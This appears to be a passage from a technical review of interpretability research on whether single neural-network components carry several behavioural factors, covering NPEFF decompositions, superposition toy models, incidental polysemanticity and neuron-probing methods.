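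Chance can't plausibly explain label-tuning, since 16 unrelated reviews would share a label only about once in 33,000 tries if half of all reviews were negative. But the top examples are often closely related. Three of the five top examples for one SST2 component are overlapping fragments of a single sentence about "urban life and the class warfare", and one CLINC150 component has five versions of a request to put a stop on a bank account. Texts this similar nearly always have the same label, so a component that merely grouped similar wording would also be label-tuned. Label-tuning therefore shows that a component is sensitive to something correlated with the correct answer, but only an intervention can show that the component matters for the prediction.

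The components that fail both tests are hard to interpret. They make up about 16% of the total on SST2, 57% on CLINC150 and 62% on Yahoo Answers. One SST2 component responds to comments on a film's length, including a complaint ("seems twice as long as its 83 minutes") and a compliment ("its three-hour running time plays closer to two"), so it has an obvious theme but can't be label-tuned. One Yahoo Answers component has top questions about making a paper aeroplane, David Blaine's levitation trick and how to stop your mother watching soap operas. It could be a factor for chatty "how do you" questions, a mixture of several factors, or noise.

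*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) presents a related method with the same problem. It took gradients for 5,000 documents used to fine-tune a language model and described each gradient as a sum of a few out of 500 learned directions, or "atoms". The method scores each atom by how similar the gradients of its top documents are, with a maximum of 1. Only 43 atoms scored above 0.1, and Rosser regards most of the others as noise or overly broad mixtures. Even among those 43, the score was a poor guide to an atom's effect. Changing the weights along an atom that scored 0.103 raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, while changing them along an atom for yes-or-no answers that scored 0.647 raised the share of those answers only from 39% to 51%.

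Tuning does not show how many factors a component carries. If a component carried two unrelated factors, its 16 top examples might come from both, and the mixed labels and predictions would make it look like noise. All 16 could also come from the stronger factor, and the component would then appear to carry only one. The test therefore provides evidence about polygenic behaviour but not about multi-factor components.

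### Using the components to predict labels

If NPEFF has found useful factors that other influences outweigh, giving those factors more weight should improve the model's answers. Matena and Raffel tested this on SST2 by building a simple classifier from the components. When at least 12 of a component's top 16 examples had the same correct label, the component counted as a vote for that label, weighted by its coefficient for each new review. The classifier was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model itself.

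They compared this with in-context learning, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples. With six labelled reviews in the prompt, the model's accuracy rose to 91.6%. The classifier agreed with the model on 89.0% of reviews when the model had examples and 69.2% when it did not. If the classifier and the model with examples had made mistakes independently, they would have agreed on about 82%. Matena and Raffel conclude that much of the improvement comes from abilities the model already had, and that the examples mainly help it apply them to the task.

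This makes the idea of useful but outweighed factors more credible, since the weights that the model uses for the wrong answers contain enough information to recover many of the right ones. However, a similar classifier built from gradient clusters reached 84.8% accuracy and agreed with the prompted model on 86.3% of reviews. Most of the improvement is therefore available without allowing several factors per prediction. The comparison with prompting is also uneven, because the component classifier uses thousands of correct labels to assign its votes, while the prompt contains six. (The researchers did use more labels to choose those six, which were the best of 50 random sets.)

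### Do the components have recognizable themes?

Matena and Raffel also asked people whether the top examples had anything in common. For each of Yahoo Answers and TriviaQA, they prepared 100 groups of five examples. Half the groups contained the top examples for a component, and the other half contained random examples as controls. Two people and Gemini 3 Thinking, a language model from Google, rated each group. The raters could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no", and "maybe" counted as finding a theme.

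| | Components with a theme (people) | Random groups with a theme (people) | Agreement between people | Components with a theme (Gemini) | Random groups with a theme (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 78% | 3% | 89% | 96% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 1% | 93% | 88% | 0% |

Gemini also found themes in 92% of the GPT-2 Medium components for Yahoo Answers and in none of the random groups. The random groups show that the raters weren't finding themes everywhere, but nobody rated components from other methods, so it's unknown whether NPEFF produces clearer themes than they do. The percentages are rough estimates because only 50 of the 2,048 components were rated for each task.

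A theme in five examples may also be a poor description of what a component responds to. Matena and Raffel examined one SST2 component whose top examples praised an actor's or director's work. The model classified all of the top 128 examples as positive, although seven were labeled negative, and 106 of the 128 mentioned someone by name. Rewriting the reviews to make them negative reduced the average coefficient from 0.192 to 0.014, while removing the names reduced it only to 0.094, so praise matters more than names. But some reviews they wrote to fit the theme, including one praising Meryl Streep's technical skill and empathy, had a coefficient of exactly zero. The theme is a reasonable summary of the top examples, but it does not reliably predict when the component will matter.

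### Changing the weights

Each NPEFF component is a direction in the weights, so one can test it by changing the weights along that direction. If the component matters specifically for its top examples, the model's predictions on those examples should change much more than its predictions on others.

The compressed directions are too short to add to the model, so Matena and Raffel first reconstructed full-length versions. They used compressed sensing, a technique that can recover a long list of numbers from a short one if most of the entries are close to zero. They then removed most of each direction's overlap with other components, to make the change more specific, and added the result to the model's weights. They divided the average KL divergence on the component's top 16 examples by the average on random examples. A ratio of 1 would mean that the change affected both sets equally. The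 table shows the geometric mean across components.

| Method | SST2 | Yahoo Answers | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| NPEFF on gradients only | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.79 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| SVD of gradients | 5.55 | 4.48 | 2.34 | 3.95 |

The top examples had slightly smaller Fisher matrices overall than the random examples, so a typical weight change would, if anything, affect them less. In GPT-2 Medium, NPEFF's ratios were 37.0 on SST2 and 34.4 on Yahoo Answers, compared with 3.77 and 9.66 for clustering. The researchers tried each change in both directions and reported the larger effect, and they tested components on examples that the algorithm had used to learn them. Both choices favour high ratios, but neither seems likely to account for ratios of this size.

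These results fill the main gap in the tuning test by showing that the components affect predictions rather than merely correlating with them, but they do not show how the components do so. Matena and Raffel warn against treating the theme of a component's top examples as the algorithm the model uses.

They suggest that clusters do worse because several factors contribute to each gradient. Even if one factor dominates a cluster, others that often occur with it will affect the cluster's average gradient, so changing the weights along that average will disturb them too. The gradient-only variant somewhat supports this explanation. It uses the same kind of gradients as clustering but can divide each one among several components, and its effects were more selective on all four tasks. The difference on SST2 could again be partly due to the sign of the gradients.

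The gradient-only variant was also more selective than full NPEFF, even though nearly all its components on Yahoo Answers were prediction-tuned. Matena and Raffel attribute this to its focus on the dominant factors behind the chosen answer, since removing those has a large effect. A method that found only the strongest factor behind each prediction could therefore do very well on this test, so high selectivity does not show that a method finds polygenic factors.

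A high ratio also doesn't rule out a second factor in the same component. If a fraction $f$ of random examples changed as much as the top examples do on average, the ratio could not exceed $1/f$. A ratio of 16.5 is therefore compatible with an equally strong effect on up to 6% of all the reviews, and a ratio of 45.1 with one on about 2% of the trivia questions. Those examples might be unrelated to the component's apparent theme. A single average can't show whether they are, because that requires sorting the affected examples by behaviour.

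### The number of components and the random seed

The method does not determine how many factors a model has. Matena and Raffel checked whether the narrower components that appear at higher settings of $C$ keep the prediction tuning of the broader ones they split from. On SST2, 85.9% of the narrower components had the same tuning as the broader one they matched, compared with only 47.1% on CLINC150. The CLINC150 figure may be lower because some of the broader components had several preferred answers and only looked tuned to one. If so, a component that passes the tuning test at one setting of $C$ can turn out to be a mixture at a higher one.

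One Yahoo Answers component shows how fine the divisions can get. It responds to questions such as "What is your favorite Coldplay song?" and to similar questions about cities, animals and file formats. It responds almost as strongly to "least favorite", which makes sense because the topic is the same. But its coefficient for "What is your favorite song?" is zero, and a different component responds to that question. It isn't obvious that a model could learn to recognize the topic of one of these questions without learning the other, so the two components may well be a single factor that NPEFF has divided.

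The test results also depend on the number of components. When the researchers learned components from half of the CLINC150 examples and tested them on the rest, the share tuned to labels but not predictions was 0% with 32 components, 13.7% with 512 and 8.0% with 2,048. Although the share fell between 512 and 2,048, the number of such components rose from about 70 to about 160. The percentages are useful for comparing methods under the same conditions, but they don't measure how polygenic the model is.

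Random initialization had less effect on the share, which ranged across five seeds from 14.6% to 16.0% on SST2 and from 18.9% to 21.3% on CLINC150. The individual components were less stable. The researchers paired components from different runs and measured the similarity of their coefficients on a scale from 0 to 1. On SST2, the average similarity was 0.83 with 32 components but 0.61 with 512, which suggests that many of the narrower components depend partly on the initialization. The directions in the weights were more consistent, at 0.93 and 0.85.

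### Checking against known factors

Nobody knows which factors a model uses in any of these tasks, such as when SmolLM2 classifies a film review, so nobody can check whether NPEFF found them. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) avoided this problem in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* by building small networks whose parts they knew. They cite NPEFF as an earlier way of dividing a model's weights into parts, but their own method uses a different kind of gradient, one that describes how to move the output for one input closer to the output for another. As in NPEFF, a few shared directions have to account for each example.

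One of the networks Chrisman and colleagues tested had to pass five features through a two-dimensional layer and then reproduce them. The method found five directions, one for each feature, almost exactly parallel to the ones the network used. Changing the weights along one direction mainly affected inputs containing that feature, with small effects on inputs whose features overlapped with it. The reconstruction error was still 19%, so an imperfect fit does not by itself mean that the components are wrong. However, they set the number of components to five because they knew there were five features, and a researcher studying a language model would not know the number in advance.

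Success also depends on how pieces of a model are grouped. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an undated, unreviewed report by Mayner, compared ways of grouping small pieces of a network's weights. The prediction was that similarity based on Fisher information would recover the known mechanisms best, but grouping pieces that were active on the same inputs did better. The experiment did not test NPEFF, which finds its directions in a different way, but the result makes it risky to assume that predictions with similar Fisher matrices share a mechanism.

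## Why would training put several factors into one component?

Matena and Raffel's tests don't settle whether single components carry several factors, but there are theoretical reasons to expect that many do. The best known is that if a layer has fewer dimensions than there are useful features, the network must either drop some features or let them share dimensions. Sharing can also arise by chance, from the choice of axes, or because two factors nearly always occur together in the training data.

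### Compressing sparse features

*Toy Models of Superposition* studies the shortage in a network small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, each standing for one feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list $x$ into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ activations and then tries to rebuild the original:

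$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that feature $i$ gets in the hidden layer. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of constants. Training minimizes the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets the cost of errors on feature $i$. Each feature has its own output, and the network could reproduce one without the others, so in this model every feature also counts as a behavioural factor.

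Without the ReLU, the network stores only the $m$ most important features, because storing more never helps. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are common, but once they are rare enough, it stores extra ones in overlapping directions. In a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the less important features began to overlap first, and the most important ones followed when features were rarer still.

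The smallest example has two features and one dimension. The network can keep only feature 1 ($W=[1,0]$), keep only feature 2 ($W=[0,1]$), or store them as opposites ($W=[1,-1]$), which gives $h = x_1 - x_2$. A positive $h$ means feature 1 and a negative $h$ means feature 2, but the features cancel if both are present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the errors when each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability $p$. A network that drops one feature and always outputs zero for it has an average error of $p$. A network that stores them as opposites gets both wrong, but only when both are present, so its average error is $2p^2$. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half.

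Importance shifts this threshold. If feature 2 has importance $I<1$ and feature 1 has importance 1, dropping feature 2 costs $Ip$ and sharing costs $(1+I)p^2$, so sharing wins when

$$p < \frac{I}{1+I}$$

A feature one tenth as important as its rival is therefore worth storing only if features are present less than about 9% of the time. At the threshold, the best $W$ jumps directly from $[1,0]$ to $[1,-1]$. The constants $b$ let a network output the average value of a dropped feature instead of zero, which moves the threshold but doesn't remove the jump. *Toy Models of Superposition* found this jump both in the calculation and in trained networks, and compares it to a phase change in physics.

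### Three features in two dimensions

With three equally important, equally rare features and two dimensions, the best arrangement is to point them 120 degrees apart:

$$W_1=(1,\,0),\qquad W_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad W_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The activation on the first axis is then $h_1 = x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3$, so it depends on all three features. To rebuild a feature, the network projects $h$ onto that feature's direction and applies the ReLU. The table shows the result with $b=0$.

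| Features present (at strength 1) | First axis | Second axis | Readings before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −½ | 0.87 | −½, 1, −½ | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½ | 0.87 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the overlaps produce negative readings, which the ReLU removes, so the output is exact. When two are present, each comes out at half strength. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no features. The arrangement works only because the features are rare and seldom occur together.

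Ablating the first axis by setting it to zero removes feature 1 from the output entirely and reduces the output for feature 2 or 3, when present alone, from 1 to 0.75. The axis is therefore a multi-factor component, although it matters more for one factor than for the others. Any other axis in the plane would also carry at least two features, because no axis is perpendicular to two of the three directions at once. For example, the axis perpendicular to $W_1$ has zero weight on feature 1 but weights of 0.87 and −0.87 on the other two.

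### A whole dimension, a fraction or none

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe sharing in terms of capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets:

$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

In the 120-degree arrangement, each of the three features has capacity $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=\tfrac23$, so their capacities add up to 2, the number of available dimensions. A feature has capacity ½ if it is stored opposite one other feature, 1 if it has a dimension to itself, and 0 if it is dropped. The total capacity can never exceed the number of dimensions.

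If a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for one feature than for another, the network can lower its loss by moving some capacity from the second feature to the first. At the best allocation, extra capacity therefore reduces the loss equally for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets a whole dimension if its benefit from extra capacity is still above this common level at capacity 1, and none if its benefit is below that level even at capacity 0. Features share dimensions only if capacity has diminishing returns. If each increment of capacity reduced the loss more than the last, the best allocation would give each feature a whole dimension or none.

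Scherlis and colleagues calculated the allocation for a network that has to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$ with fewer neurons than features, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. They assumed independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. The result depends on the kurtosis $k=\mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$, which is high for a quantity that is usually zero but occasionally large. When $k>3$,

$$C_i=\begin{cases}0 & v_i\le \dfrac{2\lambda}{k-1}\\[2mm] \text{a fraction} & \dfrac{2\lambda}{k-1}<v_i<\lambda\\[2mm] 1 & v_i\ge\lambda\end{cases}$$

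where $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. When $k\le 3$, sharing never pays.

If a feature takes a uniformly random value whenever it is present, $k=9/(5p)$, so sharing requires $p$ to be below 0.6. Suppose there are two dimensions for three features with $p=0.1$, and two of the features have importance 1. By this rule, the third gets a whole dimension if its importance is at least 1.79, nothing if it is 0.12 or less, and a fraction of a dimension if it is in between. If all three are equally important, each gets two thirds of a dimension. At $p=0.6$, the third feature is stored in full if it is more important than the other two and dropped if it is less important.

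This makes features of moderate importance the most likely to share, but how wide that moderate range is depends on the network. With six features in three dimensions, the compression network sometimes made a feature share even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than the rest.

Capacity also doesn't determine how many features one neuron mixes. In the compression network, features often form small groups, such as pairs and triangles, and features in different groups don't interfere with each other, so with the right axes each neuron would mix only a few. In the network that computes squares, all the features that share capacity form one large group, and neurons mix many of them whichever axes one chooses.

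### Sharing neurons to compute

The hidden layer of the compression network has no activation function, so rotating the layer and its weights together leaves the output unchanged, which makes the layer's axes arbitrary. Most neurons in real networks have an activation function, which acts on each neuron separately and gives the axes a meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* also covers this case, with a network that has to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. Since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, an exact solution takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features exactly.

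Each neuron responded to a single feature when features were common, but neurons responded to several when features were rare. In between, the same network contained both kinds, and the single-feature neurons mostly responded to the most important features. Many of the shared neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so anyone who looked only at their strongest activations would think they responded to one feature.

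Later theoretical work limits how far such sharing can go. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit for networks that compute many simple logical functions of rare features, such as "A and B are both present". A layer of $m$ neurons can store exponentially many features, but a network of fixed depth and precision that is flexible enough to compute any set of such functions from a large family can compute only about $m^2/\log m$ functions. That is still far more than one function per neuron, and Adler and Shavit constructed networks that come close to the limit by sharing neurons.

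A construction doesn't show that training would find it, and the experiments on this point disagree. Shi and colleagues trace the dispute through three studies:

- Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 rare features. The loss was lower than if the network had served 50 features perfectly and dropped the other 50, which suggested that neurons were sharing the work.
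- Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the design of that network had mixed the features into one another's targets. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.
- Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the clean version of the task. With squared error, the network served half the features and dropped the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, it served all of them. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

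Raising errors to the fourth power penalizes one large error much more than several small ones, so dropping a feature completely adds a lot to the loss. The loss function therefore determined whether features shared neurons in this task; rare features and a shortage of neurons were not enough on their own. Language models train on yet another loss, so neither result carries over to them directly.

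### Sharing by chance

A neuron can also end up with several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, and their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how it arises in a version of the compression network.

Training starts from random weights, so each feature happens to have a slightly larger weight on one neuron than on the others. The researchers added a penalty on the total size of the activations (L1 regularization). Training strengthens a feature's weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that had the largest weight at the start.

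Two features have the same leading neuron with probability $1/m$, where $m$ is now the number of neurons. Since $n$ features form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, the expected number of collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons this comes to 4,950/1,000, or about five collisions, even though there are ten neurons for every feature.

The outcome depends on the signs of the two weights. If they are the same, each feature shows up in the other's output, and training shrinks one or both weights until the neuron no longer represents at least one of the features. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, so training does not separate the features. The signs are random, so about half the collisions should last, leaving two or three shared neurons in this example. In experiments with networks of different widths, the number of polysemantic neurons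 fell with width roughly as predicted. Adding neurons reduces collisions only slowly. Even with 5,000 neurons for 100 features, one would still expect about one initial collision.

Every training input in these experiments contained exactly one feature, so two features on the same neuron could not cancel. A commenter on the report predicted that most of the sharing would disappear if features occurred together often enough. One of the researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test the prediction. L1 regularization is also uncommon in practice, although Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

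*Toy Models of Superposition*, by contrast, recommends L1 regularization to remove superposition, though this also makes the network drop less important features. The two findings are compatible because the penalty concentrates each feature on fewer neurons, which reduces mixing overall but doesn't prevent two features from ending up on the same neuron.

The preliminary report also suggests trying to separate such features by duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. If the copies then specialized in different features, that would be some evidence that the network didn't need to combine them.

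### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Mixing can also come from the way a network arranges or encodes its features. Their directions may be perpendicular but not line up with the neurons, like the two along the diagonals of a two-neuron layer, and some tasks even favour this. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity

$$xy=\tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\right]$$

with some neurons responding to the sum and others to the difference. Someone who varied $x$ and $y$ separately would find that every neuron responds to both. But if the rest of the network uses only the product, each neuron carries part of one factor. Such neurons are polysemantic without being multi-factor.

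The representation may also be nonlinear, so that the size of an activation matters as well as its direction. For example, a neuron might activate near 1 for recipes and near 3 for legal documents, and later layers might respond differently to the two ranges. The neuron would then carry two factors along a single direction. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reports related evidence from an image network, where scaling a layer's activations without changing their direction could change what later layers represented.

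Finally, the network may use combinations of neurons as a code, with no separate feature for each item. Ten neurons that are either on or off have 1,024 possible patterns, enough to give each of 1,000 memorized facts a different one. Each neuron would then be on for roughly half the facts, so switching it off would corrupt all of those. Mathematical proofs of how much a network can store rely on such codes, but the codes often need extremely precise weights, so training is unlikely to produce them in that form. A looser version is more plausible when a network has to memorize a lot of arbitrary data.

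### Factors that occur together

Most of these calculations assume that features occur independently, but in real text "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested pairs of features that always occurred together but with unrelated strengths. When there was enough room, the network gave the two features perpendicular directions. With less room, it placed them close together, and with even less, it stored only their combination, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, and dropped their difference. This merging was strongest when the features were common.

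In the extreme case, two features always have the same strength as well. Their difference is then zero on every training input, so a network that can't tell them apart makes no errors, and training does not push it to separate them. The component carries one factor, because the network has learned a single rule that covers both features and could not have one without the other. A researcher who tested the network on inputs with only one of the features might wrongly conclude that the component carries two.

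Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. They found that overlap between related words can be useful. If "December" slightly raises the output for "Christmas", the result is more often right than wrong. Words with related meanings clustered together in networks with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Storing 10,000 words in separate directions of length 1 takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, whereas storing the 200 main patterns of co-occurrence takes about 200, so the penalty favours the shared patterns.

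In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues showed that width affects how a network represents features. They used 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle that reflected these correlations. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it stored them as pairs of opposites, and with 12, it gave each feature its own dimension.

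Correlations between inputs also affect whether the same features share a component in different training runs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the angles between features across 10 networks for each kind of data. The similarity between networks, where 1 means identical patterns of angles, was about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80 to 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated.

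*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that, at least in sparse autoencoders, features merge because they often occur together, whether or not they are correlated. For example, two features that each appear independently in 90% of inputs are uncorrelated, but they occur together in 81% of inputs.

### Predictions about width, sparsity and axes

These explanations make different predictions about which factors share a component and what would separate them.

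| Reason for sharing | Factors that share | Effect of a wider layer | Effect of rarer features | Effect of changing the axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | Less important ones that seldom occur together | Less sharing, and none once every useful feature has a dimension | More sharing | May reduce mixing but can't end it |
| Chance collisions | Arbitrary pairs that differ between training runs | Less sharing, but some remains even with many spare neurons | Probably more sharing, because the features cancel less often | None, because both features lie on the same line |
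| Perpendicular features that don't line up with neurons | Any | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Separates them completely |
| Correlated factors | Related ones, often the same across runs | Separates them | Less merging | None if the network has dropped the difference |
| Nonlinear representations or codes | Any | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Rotation alone doesn't separate them |

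A neuron that responds to both cats and car fronts could result from a shortage of dimensions or from chance. Training the network again from different seeds would help to tell which, because chance would be unlikely to keep putting the same pair in one neuron. Correlated factors better explain a component shared by "December" and "Christmas". Making features rarer could distinguish a shortage from correlation, since it should increase sharing caused by a shortage and reduce merging caused by correlation.

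According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. Researchers don't know the full list of features in a language model, so they can't check directly whether there are more features than dimensions or how often two features occur together. They can more easily vary the model's width. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a few blocks of neurons for each token, so they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation.

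## What do the inputs that activate a component reveal about how many factors it carries?

Most of these explanations predict that a component will respond to unrelated inputs. The simplest way to check is to run text through a model and see what activates the component, without changing the model. Researchers may read ten examples or test a prediction on thousands.

### Reading the strongest activations

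The quickest test is to record a neuron's activation on every sentence in a dataset and read the ten or twenty sentences with the highest values. If they share a theme, it is natural to take that theme as what the neuron detects. (Matena and Raffel looked for themes in their components' top examples in much the same way.)

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model that can summarise a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron. In a dataset of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about events with exact dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In novels, they were about characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets.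 Each dataset on its own suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings had nothing in common.

Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the sentences that most activated a neuron or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but only 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

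This may not mean that a typical neuron carries two or three factors, because the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random directions, which have no special role in the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, and partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore often neighbours that resemble each other. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

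Top examples from a single dataset can therefore make a multi-factor component look as if it had one meaning, and those from several datasets can make a component look multi-factor when their themes reflect the datasets rather than the component. BERT's summary numbers are also an unfavourable case. No activation function acts on them one at a time, so there is little reason for features to line up with them. Even so, for about 2% of the neuron-word pairs tested, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer in all four datasets as the activation rose.

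### Sampling weaker activations

Examining more of a neuron's activation range can reveal what its top examples leave out. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) counted how many different tokens accounted for at least 95% of a neuron's activations, including weak ones. In the lower half of the largest models, one to five tokens were enough for a substantial share of neurons. But those tokens could still be unrelated to each other, and the remaining activations, up to 5%, could reflect something else.

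A component's weak and strong activations may also correspond to different concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) tested this on latents from a sparse autoencoder. Masking a latent only within the activation range associated with a concept suppressed that concept about as well as masking the whole latent, and did less damage to related concepts.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) automates a wider search. The method takes 1,000 passages spread over the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. One neuron in GPT-2 XL responded to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, although an earlier OpenAI study had labelled it as possibly responding to a single concept. But the search leaves out the other 99% of passages. It also ranks passages of up to 512 tokens by their average activation,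 so it could miss a neuron's strong response to a single word.

### Testing a description on new text

A description is more convincing if it predicts activations on text not used to write it. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses two such tests. In "detection", a language model is given the description and predicts which new passages activate the component. In "fuzzing", it predicts whether the activating tokens have been marked correctly.

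Another test is to write new passages that fit the description and measure how strongly they activate the component. Plausible descriptions can fail this test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports on a latent listed in a public database as responding to web development instructions. Passages written to match that description did not activate it, but passages about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

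PRISM's results show how hard it is to judge whether several descriptions of a neuron are better than one. The measure is the probability that a passage written to fit a description activates the neuron more than an ordinary passage does, so guessing would score 0.5. On GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an older method that writes only one. But choosing the best of five inflates the score. Even with descriptions taken from other neurons, the best of five scored 0.65. PRISM's real descriptions also averaged 0.65 when all five were counted, about the same as the older method. The real descriptions do contain information about their neurons, since 0.85 is well above 0.65, but their advantage over a single description is smaller than the gap between 0.85 and 0.64.

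A high score for a description doesn't rule out a second factor. Suppose 95 of every 100 passages that activate a neuron are about deaths and the other five are numbered lists. The description "deaths" would cover 95% of the activating passages but none of the lists.

### Predicting a property from a few neurons

Sparse probing is a way to search for neurons that respond to a chosen property of the text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the property from a model's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to $k$ neurons and varied $k$ from 256 down to 1. If one neuron is enough to tell whether a text is French, the model may have a dedicated French neuron. They tested more than 100 properties, from verb tense to programming language, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

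In the early layers, they found neurons that each respond to several unrelated phrases. They probed for 21 compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many individual neurons seemed almost perfect at recognising one compound, but also responded to many unrelated phrases when tested on a wider range of text. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The model could still identify "social security" by combining three of these shared neurons, because only that phrase activated all three strongly enough to give a high total.

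The middle layers contained neurons that seemed to respond to only one property of the context. One was active on the word "return" only in Go code. Another responded to French, and setting it to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% while barely affecting other languages. In the largest model, removing a French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons apparently monosemantic but consider monosemanticity extremely difficult to prove. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, so even the label "French" is only approximate. A neuron could also respond to something so rare that a random sample would never include it.

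The F1 score measures a probe's success and is high only if the probe finds most of the true cases with few false positives. One neuron scored above 0.95 for recognising the titles of scientific papers, yet fewer than half of its activations were on paper titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the random comparison tokens to affect the score. These two kinds of input have an obvious property in common, but a neuron that responds to two unrelated kinds could also score highly for one of them.

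If a model needs several neurons to recognise athletes, it might be combining shared neurons, or it might have separate neurons for football, baseball and other sports, each with a single meaning. When the researchers averaged each neuron's activation on every word in the vocabulary, they found that the "athlete" neurons responded to anything connected with a sport, except for the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

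Later work has confirmed that both kinds of neuron exist, but not how common each is. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, inspected 50 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many features found by transcoders, which are wide networks trained to imitate a layer, are really "neurons in disguise". These results are compatible, because a small set of neurons can control a behaviour even if each one also does other things.

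### Scoring how many concepts a component responds to

Several recent measures try to put a number on polysemanticity. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces one for images. A separate image model measures the similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of images, and pairs that both activate the neuron strongly count for more. If $a_n$ is the neuron's activation on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weighted average is

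$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\ne m}a_n a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\ne m}a_n a_m}$$

(The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, which could not give scores near 1 for neurons that respond to only a few images, as the paper reports.)

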